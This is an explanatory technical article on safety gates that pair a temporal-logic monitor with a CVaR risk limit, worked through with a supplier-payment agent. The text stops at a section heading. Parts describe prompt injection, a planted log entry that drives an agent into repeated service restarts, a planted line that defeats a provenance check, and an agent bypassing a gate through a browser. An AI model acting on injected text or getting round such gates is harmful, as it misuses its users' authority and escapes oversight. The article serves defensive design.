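# Two-layer safety gates that combine a temporal-logic monitor with a probabilistic risk limit

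## What a two-layer safety gate is

A two-layer safety gate is a component that checks each action an automated system proposes, such as a payment, a steering command or the deletion of a file, before the action takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or replace it with another. One layer, the logic monitor, is a deterministic program that checks the proposed action and the record of past events against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The other, the risk layer, estimates how badly the action could turn out and blocks it when the estimate exceeds a set limit.

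Designers need a gate when they cannot verify the part that makes the decisions. They call that part untrusted, meaning only that nobody has proved it correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the infusion pump must be safe whatever the patient does. Designers of learned controllers, planning programs and language-model agents (systems in which a language model chooses which software tools to call) face the same problem. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe how instructions hidden in a file, email or web page can make an agent carry out an attacker's commands with its user's authority.

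The basic decision rule is to execute an action only if both layers allow it. Write $h$ for the history so far and $a$ for the proposed action. Let $L(h,a)$ be true when the action breaks no rule, and $R(h,a)$ be true when its estimated risk is within the limit. Then

$$\text{execute}(h,a) = L(h,a) \wedge R(h,a),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Either layer can stop an action, and neither can approve one alone.

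*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, applies the same rule to a slightly different pair of gates, one that checks whether the robot's mission authorises the action and one that checks whether the action is safe. Its central theorem is that if each gate is sound, meaning that it never allows an action that breaks the property it checks, every run of the robot is both authorised and safe. The proof is that every action passes both gates in the state the robot has reached, so no step can break either property. A logic monitor can be sound, relative to its rules and the facts it receives, but a risk layer generally cannot, because an action with a low estimated risk can still end badly. A gate that combines the two therefore keeps the monitor's guarantee and adds a statistical one, which is a weaker result than the theorem about two sound gates.

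### The supplier-payment example

Consider a company that lets a software agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and proposes payments, each with a recipient and an amount. Every proposal goes to a gate with two rules and one limit:

- Rule 1: the total paid in a day never exceeds $10,000.
- Rule 2: once the company has revoked the agent's permission, the agent pays nothing more.
- Risk limit: the average loss over the worst 5% of a payment's possible outcomes is at most $1,000.

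The logic monitor enforces the two rules, and the risk layer enforces the limit. An average over the worst outcomes is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

In *What Can Be Enforced*, Ray (2026) considers a similar agent, an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. It has a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, must send nothing after the user revokes access, and must never email personal information to anyone off an approved list. A program can check the first two rules from records, but whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, and Ray leaves that decision to a judge that is sometimes wrong.

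The trace is the sequence of actions and events that have taken effect so far. A payment that the gate refuses does not enter the trace, so it does not count towards the day's total. The agent may well notice the refusal and try something else, which Ray treats as a separate problem. The gate needs the trace because actions that look harmless individually can together cause harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts prevent the service from staying up.

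A layer can err by allowing a harmful action, which is a miss, or by stopping an acceptable one, which is a false block. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the layer allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

The fallback is what happens in place of a blocked action. For a payment, it can be as simple as leaving the money where it is and asking a person. Machines that are already moving have no such easy option. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic system on board, detected the coming impact and carried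 out its fallback, which was to roll the wings level and pull up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers worried nearly as much about false blocks. One pilot in a study during development thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them without its protection. The engineers' requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors call for the opposite balance, because a door that closes on someone is much worse than one that reopens when nobody is there.

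A badly chosen fallback can itself cause harm. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A gate that only rejects the plan leaves the robot stopped, still holding the pan.

### Checking facts and estimating consequences

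To check whether a payment would take the day's total past $10,000, the monitor adds the proposed amount to the day's earlier payments, using a reliable clock to determine the day. The record also shows whether the company has revoked permission. The same record always produces the same result, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the monitor allows a harmful payment, then the record was wrong, the program had a bug, or the people who wrote the rules did not think of that kind of harm.

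The ledger doesn't show whether an invoice is forged, or whether the company could recover its money if it paid a forged one. The answers depend on future events or facts the gate can't observe, so the risk layer has to estimate them from a model or past cases. An estimate can be right on average but wrong about a particular payment. Even with a perfect estimate, losses can still occur because a risk limit allows a stated amount of risk, whereas Rule 2 allows no late payments.

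*ProbGuard* (2025) is a monitor for language-model agents. It simplifies the agent's surroundings into a small set of abstract states and uses a learned Markov chain, a table of how likely each state is to lead to each other state. At every step, it estimates from the current state the probability that a safety property will continue to hold, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It can therefore intervene before the agent has violated the property, but it will sometimes intervene when no violation would have occurred.

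A deterministic check such as the logic monitor can look ahead, as the risk layer does, when its designers know how the system moves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Designers of vehicle safety systems therefore work out the states from which a safe manoeuvre still exists and keep the vehicle within them. They can do this because physics limits how fast a car can stop. A payments gate has no comparable rule for determining whether an invoice is genuine, so the risk layer has to fill that sort of gap.

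### From backup controllers to tool calls

The practice of putting an unverified component behind a simpler, trusted one predates these agents. Control engineers call it runtime assurance. An early form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described for factories and defence systems in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to make software upgrades safer, because plant managers kept outdated software for fear that one bug in a new version could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority result, but this doesn't work for upgrades. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

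Simplex lets new software run a plant while a trusted safety unit stands ready to lock it into a safe state. In a demonstration, its designers invited audience members to insert bugs into a program balancing an upright pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse.

Sha later explained the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they have not. They can run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange the items, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program. It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a command to an aircraft is the correct one. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test, which is whether the system would still be within its margin of stability after the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability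 and accepts the rest, even though they may not be correct. Similarly, a payments gate checks only whether a payment is acceptable, not whether it is the best one.

Shields added temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses them to protect systems that learn by trial and error, where some trials could be dangerous. The method computes a shield in advance from temporal-logic safety rules and a rough model of the surroundings. The shield can act before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, correcting the chosen action only if that action would violate the rules. Ray places shields in the same family as the gates that now guard agents' tool calls, except that shielding assumes the relevant facts can be checked without error.

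More gates on tool calls have appeared since, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists several. AgentSpec expresses constraints as triggers, conditions and enforcement actions, and ShieldAgent derives checkable rules from policy documents. ToolSafe uses a learned model to assess each proposed call. ToolFence mixes the two approaches, combining deterministic authorisation with permissions that a judge grants.

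A version of the layered arrangement is already in wide use. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode in the coding agent Claude Code first applies explicit rules that deny an action or ask the user. A classifier then reviews tool calls and blocks any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The classifier is an LLM judge (a language model that assesses the action) rather than a calibrated limit on loss. The difference matters because a judge's score of 0.9 need not correspond to any probability of harm, let alone to a sum of money. Much of the 2026 evidence on layered gates comes from systems that use an LLM judge as the second layer.

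All of this assumes that the agent's actions pass through the gate. If the payment agent could also open a browser and log in to the company's bank, the gate's two rules would protect very little. *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 paths by which a language model's decision can reach its effect, and eight arrangements for placing controls along them. The placement involves trade-offs. For example, monitoring in the operating system's kernel observes nearly every action an agent takes but records none of the content. Kim and colleagues' definition of a guardrail includes the requirement that nothing can bypass it.

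### A pattern without a founding paper

The two-layer gate is a pattern that people have put together from runtime assurance, shielding, risk-constrained control and recent guardrails for agents, rather than from a single founding paper, and they draw the line between the layers in different places. Díaz and colleagues probably make the plainest case for a hybrid. They argue that fixed restrictions ignore context and can severely limit a versatile agent, while a model's judgement can be manipulated, so neither is enough alone. Google Cloud divides the hybrid into two named layers and puts runtime policy engines in the deterministic one. People usually picture such stacks as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up. Kim and colleagues instead divide the work by level. In their robots, a decision gate screens plans for poor sense or socially inappropriate behaviour, and an action gate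 keeps the motor commands physically safe.

Research on agents has not settled on one design either. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task. No approach they reviewed was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the original requirement's meaning and the agent's usefulness.

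RATION, a system from Du and colleagues, may be the published system most similar to the gate in the payment example. A language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit constraints, such as a permitted email recipient or a spending limit. A deterministic monitor blocks any tool call that violates one. The monitor also counts the agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact third parties, and the tokens (the units of text a model processes) it uses. It compares each count with the 95th percentile of harmless past runs of similar tasks. On DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks in the study, RATION cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%.

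Those percentile thresholds are statistical, but they measure unusual activity rather than expected loss, so a single fraudulent payment would not trip them. They also lack a firm veto. When a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. After three pauses, the threshold is more than three times its original value. The $1,000 limit in the payment example, by contrast, does not change when the agent asks repeatedly.

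## How the temporal-logic monitor works

Rule 2 of the payment example prohibits the agent from making any more payments once the company has revoked its permission. The logic monitor checks each proposed payment against this rule and returns yes or no. To make this possible, engineers write the rule as a formula and translate the formula into a small state machine, which is used to work out which state each proposed action would lead to.

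### From words to a formula

A temporal-logic formula describes a trace through propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event. Rule 2 needs two of them. "Revoked" is true at the event where the company withdraws permission, and "pay" is true at any event where the agent makes a payment. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, joins propositions with ordinary connectives such as $\neg$ ("not") and $\to$ ("if ... then"), and adds operators for time:

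- $X\,p$ means that $p$ is true at the next event.
- $F\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later event.
- $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later event.
- $p\,U\,q$ means that $q$ is true now or later, and $p$ is true at every event before that.

Rule 2 then becomes

$$G(\text{revoked} \to G\,\neg\text{pay}).$$

The outer $G$ applies the condition at every event, and the inner $G$ forbids payments from the revocation onwards. Without the inner $G$, the formula would forbid payment only at the revocation event itself, so the agent could pay at the next event.

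Under this formula, the monitor would keep blocking every payment even if the company restored permission a week later. To let payments resume, the company would need $G(\text{revoked} \to (\neg\text{pay}\;W\;\text{restored}))$. The operator $W$, or "weak until", forbids payments until the company restores permission, and permanently if it never does. The ordinary "until", $U$, would be wrong here because it also requires the company to restore permission eventually.

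Engineers can also write the rule in terms of past events, as $G(\text{pay} \to \neg P\,\text{revoked})$, where $P$ means "now or at some earlier event". The two versions are equivalent, but this one suits a gate better because the gate can check past events when a payment arrives. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this form. One rule allows an agent to take an irreversible action only after an approval. The rules are written in a first-order logic, so they can refer to "every file" or "every recipient". A rule can then require an approval for the particular file that the agent is about to delete, whereas plain LTL would need a separate proposition for each file.

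### From a formula to a verdict

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only has a finite one. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. A trace with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix.

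No program can try every infinite continuation, so the standard method, outlined in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), uses automata. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula. The program then marks each state from which the automaton can still accept some trace. If the events so far lead only to unmarked states, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the trace is a bad prefix. Repeating these steps for the negated formula finds the traces that can no longer violate the original formula. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes the result as a deterministic machine with a verdict attached to each state.

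For Rule 2, the machine needs three states:

| Current state | If the agent pays | If the company revokes permission | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Revoked | Undecided |
| Revoked | Violated | Revoked | Undecided |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | False |

No state has the verdict "true", because the agent could always make a forbidden payment later. The monitor also cannot leave the Violated state. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves the general rule that once a monitor's verdict is true or false, further events never change it.

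The gate looks up the state that a proposed payment would lead to and blocks the payment if that state is Violated. A monitor that only watched the agent would report the violation after the money had gone. In Ray's version of this construction, a blocked action leaves the machine in its current state. To enforce Rule 2, the gate has to store only whether the company has revoked permission, however long the trace becomes.

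*VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, checks rules with an SMT solver instead of an automaton. It expands each rule over the recorded events until no temporal operators remain, then gives the result to the solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

### Rules that count

Rule 1, the daily limit of $10,000, is harder to express in this scheme because propositions are only true or false and LTL cannot add amounts. *SoK* (2026) makes the same point about limits on error rates, which need either a finite encoding or a richer logic. A finite encoding of Rule 1 would need a separate state for every possible total, which is 10,001 states if all payments are in whole dollars and more than a million if they include cents, plus one state for violations.

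A counter does the same work with one number. Ray's monitors can keep a separate counter for each key, such as a recipient or a day. For Rule 1 the key is the day $d$, and the monitor allows a payment of $v$ dollars only if

$$\text{spent}_d + v \le 10{,}000.$$

Each day has its own counter, which starts at zero, so the monitor never has to subtract anything. The agent must not be able to change the clock, or it could give itself another $10,000 allowance at any time.

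The following trace shows the monitor enforcing both rules, leaving aside the risk layer:

| Event | Day's total afterwards | Permission | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: agent proposes $4,000 | $4,000 | Active | Allow |
| Monday: agent proposes $5,000 | $9,000 | Active | Allow |
| Monday: agent proposes $2,000 | $9,000 | Active | Block under Rule 1 |
| Monday: agent proposes $1,000 | $10,000 | Active | Allow |
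| Tuesday: agent proposes $3,000 | $3,000 | Active | Allow |
| Tuesday: company revokes permission | $3,000 | Revoked | None needed |
| Tuesday: agent proposes $500 | $3,000 | Revoked | Block under Rule 2 |

The $2,000 payment would have taken Monday's total to $11,000, but blocking it leaves room for the $1,000 payment. The revocation differs from the other events because the monitor must record it but cannot refuse it.

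### Measuring the margin

A true-or-false result doesn't measure how far a reading is from a limit. If the limit for a patient's blood pressure is 140, readings of 141 and 190 both break it. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities about measured quantities and gives each formula a robustness score, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it doesn't. The size of the score is the margin by which the formula holds or fails. STL operators can also carry time limits. For example, $F_{[1,3]}$ can mean "at some point between one and three hours from now".

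Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose using STL to monitor patients' care. A clinical pathway is a plan of treatment over time, covering matters such as when the patient takes medicine and what the measurements should be. They would translate the pathway into rules that a monitor on an assistive robot can check. Their example is a patient whose systolic blood pressure should stay between 110 and 140 mmHg. A reading of $b$ has the score

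$$\min(b - 110,\; 140 - b),$$

so a reading of 152 scores $\min(42, -12) = -12$. The score for "every reading is within the band" is the lowest score of any single reading. If the patient had earlier readings of 128 and 135, with scores of 12 and 5, the overall score would still be −12. Good readings cannot make up for a bad one.

The example pathway also contains rules about timing and quantity. Each pill should lower the patient's blood pressure within one to three hours, so the monitor may have to wait three hours before it can report that a pill has had no effect. The monitor uses a counter to enforce the dosage of two pills a day, as it would for the payment limit. In the invented example day, the pill dispenser opens on schedule at 21:00, then opens again at 21:02. The second opening breaks the dosage rule, so the robot locks the dispenser and alerts a clinician. Nobody has yet deployed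 this design.

A robustness score measures distance from a limit in the rule's own units, not the probability of harm. On the same illustrative day, a measurement that stops after nine seconds because of a hardware fault scores −21, but that does not make it more serious than the high blood pressure. Franchini and colleagues suggest ranking alerts by score, which would make sense only if the designers first put the rules on a common scale.

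### Which rules a gate can enforce

Rules 1 and 2 are both safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that is already a bad prefix. If $S$ is the set of traces that satisfy the rule, this means

$$\text{for every } w \notin S \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } w_{\le n}\,v \notin S \text{ for every } v,$$

where $w_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ events of $w$ and $v$ is any infinite continuation. Liveness properties, by contrast, require something to happen eventually. "The agent eventually pays this invoice" is one. No finite trace can break it, because the payment could always come later.

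A monitor can confirm that the agent has paid the invoice once it has done so. But it can never reach a verdict on $GF\,p$, which requires $p$ to happen infinitely often, because any finite trace could continue in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it. Bollig classifies such formulas as not monitorable.

In July 2026, Ray proved a theorem about which rules a gate can enforce when it must decide before each action and cannot undo anything afterwards. It has two requirements for the gate:

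- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the trace that takes effect never contains a bad prefix.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals comply with the rule, the gate allows all of them unchanged.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound for any safety property, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. The theorem is that a deterministic gate can meet both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its bad prefixes. (The rule must also be possible to satisfy.)

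The construction above proves half of the result, since the gate can follow the state machine and refuse any action that would lead to a violation. For the other half, suppose that a rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace breaks it, even though every finite beginning of that trace could still be extended into a compliant one. If an agent proposes the actions in this trace one by one, the actions proposed so far could always be the start of a compliant trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow each one. The gate therefore allows the whole trace, which breaks the rule.

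Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate blocks a payment, it may be interfering with an agent that would have sent the confirmation next. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot recall the money. Replacing the payment with another action also interferes with a compliant agent, and Ray shows that deciding at random doesn't help either. Edit automata, an older kind of enforcement machine, can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. This works only if the system can delay payments and the confirmation does not depend on the payment having gone through.

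A deadline doesn't entirely solve the problem. The rule "a confirmation must follow every payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a payment followed by 24 hours without a confirmation is a bad prefix. A monitor can therefore detect a violation, but a gate can't prevent one by refusing actions, because the passage of time is enough to break the rule. The company would do better to require confirmation before each payment, which is a different rule but one the gate can enforce.

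### Checking the rules in advance

Before using a set of rules, a company might want to check that they can block something, since a mistake could leave a rule that no sequence of actions can break. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up, go down, and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the check is as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

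The question becomes answerable for the simpler rules in Ray's restricted class, where counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule about a recipient uses only that recipient's records. The analysis is then in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may still take a very long time. Two shortcuts make this possible. Once a total has passed its limit, the analysis can ignore the exact amount. It also only has to follow one recipient, because an agent that can break a per-recipient limit can do so with a single recipient.

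Daily limits and revocation fit within this class. A rule that refunds must never exceed payments does not, because it compares two counters. Allowing such comparisons can bring back the original difficulty of predicting what a whole set of rules will do, since the difference between two rising counters can go up or down. A gate can still enforce the refund rule with one subtraction per refund.

### When a violation becomes unavoidable

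A payments gate can always follow its two rules by refusing to pay, but blocking the commands sent to a moving car does not stop the car.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 10 m from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 12.5 \text{ m}.$$

The car has not yet broken the rule $G\,\neg\text{collision}$, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A monitor that has only the formula will return "undecided", since the formula contains no physics and a car that stopped instantly would satisfy it. Bollig's more general definition of a monitor counts only the continuations that a model of the system permits. With the braking limit in the model, the verdict at 10 m is "false", which is correct but too late to prevent the collision.

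A shield keeps the system out of states where a violation has become unavoidable. At a distance of $d$ metres, this car can stop only if $v^2 \le 8d$, so a shield would hold it below about 8.9 m/s at 10 m from the wall. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that building the model behind such calculations is a large part of the work. Engineers must write the model in a specialised language and leave out irrelevant details without leaving out any dangers. If the surroundings behave randomly, a probabilistic shield compares the chance of a violation with a threshold. When no available action is acceptable, the paper's shield for restricting an agent's choices permits the least risky ones, so it can no longer keep to its threshold.

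Abate and colleagues combine the monitor with a backup controller instead of working out every safe state in advance. They begin with a region in which the backup controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, their program gets the main controller's planned commands and simulates the system and the monitor's state machine together. If the plan leads back to the safe region without breaking the rule, the program carries out the first command and saves the rest. If not, it carries out the saved plan and then uses the backup controller permanently. The main controller can therefore leave the safe region, but only when the simulation shows that its plan leads back.

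### Where the facts come from

All these guarantees depend on the propositions being evaluated correctly. Ray's theorem assumes that they are, even when a fallible judge evaluates them, as when deciding whether an email contains personal data. If the judge misses a home address, the monitor will let the email through even if the monitor itself works perfectly.

Robots that rely on cameras have the same problem. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a rule might depend on a proposition such as "the gripper is holding an object". Deciding whether this is true normally requires a purpose-built detector, which makes its own errors. The paper instead uses a general image model to convert the camera's picture and some reference pictures into lists of numbers, and treats the proposition as true when the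 lists are close enough. This avoids building a detector for every new proposition, but the result is still an estimate.

Even facts that need no judgement can be missing from the records. Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of attacks on AI agents. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so a rule that forbids transfers without approval flags every transfer, and a list of risky actions would give the same results. The rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues also found errors in their program for translating tool names into propositions. It identified approvals by searching for "ack", as in "acknowledge", which matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

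An attacker may also be able to add false facts to the record. Some of the rules in the same study checked where information, such as a payee, had come from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the information to the specific lookup that produced it. On STAC, the monitoring program MonPoly, its formally verified core VeriMon and the separately developed DejaVu all flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks.

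Formal proof can remove many errors from the monitor's code. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work alongside people. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about programs. The monitor uses the robot's distance from a person, its speed and the force of any contact to classify the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then lets the robot continue, slows it, stops it or triggers an emergency stop. Rashid proves that the robot continues unrestricted only when the monitor has classified the risk as safe, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy permits. The proofs cover the code that runs, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified one.

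But the theorems hold for any distance settings, including bad ones. If an engineer sets the stopping threshold at one centimetre, the robot may still hit someone even though the monitor satisfies every theorem. The proofs also don't cover the sensors, and Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot. The monitor doesn't check temporal rules yet either. It judges each moment separately, so it could not enforce a rule like "do not restart until a person has inspected the robot".

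### Reading the history and tracking the state

A rule with access to the history can still fail if it doesn't extract the right information. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but it breaks company policy in only one of them. In one pair, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product page. The update needs approval, which it has only in the harmless version.

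A judge that received only the final action and the policies detected 9% of the violations. A judge that also received the history and relevant records, and had to work out the current state of the task before ruling, detected 96%. Both judges were language models, so these figures do not measure how well a logic monitor would do.

Cong and colleagues also tested existing kinds of guardrail on the same violations. Rules that checked one step at a time missed all of them. Rules that could read the history but did not work out the state of the task missed 92%. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the whole history, did best but still missed 39%.

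The benchmark's designers deliberately made it hard for rules by choosing violations that no single step reveals and excluding those that a recognisable pattern of steps would give away. Even so, the approval example is simple for a temporal-logic monitor if someone has written the rule $G(\text{publish} \to P\,\text{approved})$ and the monitor receives a record of each approval. The monitor's state machine then stores whether approval has been given, which is all it needs to check the rule. With many products, the rule would also have to match each approval to the right update, which again requires a first-order logic or a separate record for each product.

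Someone has to think of each such rule first. Franchini and colleagues could draw on hospitals' existing written descriptions of how care should proceed, but they would still need templates or a special tool to turn a clinician's plan into formulas. The company in the payment example has written only two rules, and the agent would break neither by paying $9,000 on a forged invoice on a quiet morning while its permission is still valid.

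## How the risk of an action is measured

Only the risk layer could stop that $9,000 payment. It estimates the company's possible losses and the probability of each, combines them into a single number and compares that number with the limit. There are several ways to calculate this number, and one may allow a payment that another would block.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) calls any such reduction a risk metric. The two simplest are the average loss and the worst possible loss, and both have obvious faults. A passenger would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Limiting the worst possible loss is too strict, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive. The worst possible result of almost any payment is losing all of it, so a $1,000 limit on the worst case would block almost every payment above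 $1,000.

### Three measures between the extremes

Let $X$ be the loss from an action. A chance constraint limits the probability that the loss exceeds some amount $c$:

$$P(X > c) \le \alpha.$$

With $c = 0$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, it allows a payment only if the probability of losing anything is at most 5%.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

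$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{z : P(X > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

Limiting VaR to $c$ is the same test as the chance constraint, because $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X) \le c$ exactly when $P(X > c) \le \alpha$.

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, is VaR averaged over every level from 0 to $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

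Some authors label the same quantities by the other 95%, so a "95% CVaR" and a "5% CVaR" can be the same number.

### Two payments

Suppose the full amount of a payment is lost if it goes to a fraudster instead of a genuine supplier, and nothing is lost otherwise. Payment A is for $4,000 and has a 1% chance of total loss. Payment B is for $9,000 and has a 3% chance.

The worst 5% of A's outcomes consists of the 1% in which the company loses $4,000 and another 4% in which it loses nothing. For B, the split is 3% and 2%. Therefore

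$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(A) = \frac{1\% \times 4{,}000 + 4\% \times 0}{5\%} = \$800,$$

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(B) = \frac{3\% \times 9{,}000 + 2\% \times 0}{5\%} = \$5{,}400.$$

| | Payment A | Payment B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $40 | $270 |
| VaR at 5% | $0 | $0 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | $800 | $5,400 |
| At most a 5% chance of any loss | Pass | Pass |
| CVaR of at most $1,000 | Pass | Fail |

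Given the same estimates, a gate with the chance constraint would allow both payments, but a gate with the CVaR limit would block B.

People often describe CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that this is wrong in general, because it holds for smoothly spread losses but not for all-or-nothing ones. Payment A has a VaR of zero. Its losses above zero average $4,000, and its losses of zero or more average $40, but neither figure is the CVaR. The correct calculation averages the worst 5% of outcomes by probability, including only as much of the no-loss outcome as is needed to reach 5%. The definition for such cases comes from *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

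For any all-or-nothing payment of $v$ dollars with loss probability $p$, the CVaR over the worst 5% is $v \times \min(1,\, p/0.05)$. The $1,000 limit therefore allows a loss probability of up to 1.25% on a $4,000 payment, but only about 0.56% on a $9,000 one.

### What each measure ignores

A chance constraint ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off. Payment B would still pass if it were for $9 million. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example with two robot controllers. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99, so a robot minimising VaR would choose the second. A robot minimising CVaR would make the sensible choice and pick the first. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards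 for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

The VaR of two risks together can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. If the agent makes two payments like B and the frauds are independent, the chance of at least one loss is $1 - 0.97^2 = 5.91\%$. Each payment passes the chance constraint and has a VaR of zero, but the pair fails the constraint and has a VaR of $9,000. By contrast, the CVaR of a pair is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

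CVaR also has a limitation, since it ignores everything outside the worst 5% of outcomes. A $900 payment can't have a CVaR above $900, so it passes the $1,000 limit even if the invoice is certainly forged. The chance constraint would block it. A company that is concerned about frequent small losses as well as rare large ones would need both limits.

Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that ignoring the far tail, as VaR does, can be an advantage when the tail is poorly modelled. CVaR gives a better picture of extreme losses only if those losses have been estimated correctly. CVaR is still the better choice for a payments gate, because the payment amount is known and caps the loss. The probability is less certain, but both measures need it.

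Another problem is that, when information arrives in stages, the gate can block a payment today that it is certain to allow tomorrow. Suppose that by tomorrow the company will know which of two equally likely situations applies to a supplier. In one, a payment has a 10% chance of losing $1,000. In the other, it has a 1% chance of losing $5,000. The CVaR is $1,000 in both, so the payment will pass tomorrow whatever the company learns. Today, however, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 0.5% chance of losing $5,000 and a 4.5% chance of losing $1,000, so the CVaR is $1,400 and the gate would block the payment.

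Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of time consistency. They fix it by working backwards, applying the measure one step at a time. Here that means taking the CVaR of tomorrow's CVaR, which is $1,000. They concede that the result is harder to interpret because it is no longer the average over any particular set of final outcomes.

### Where the estimates come from

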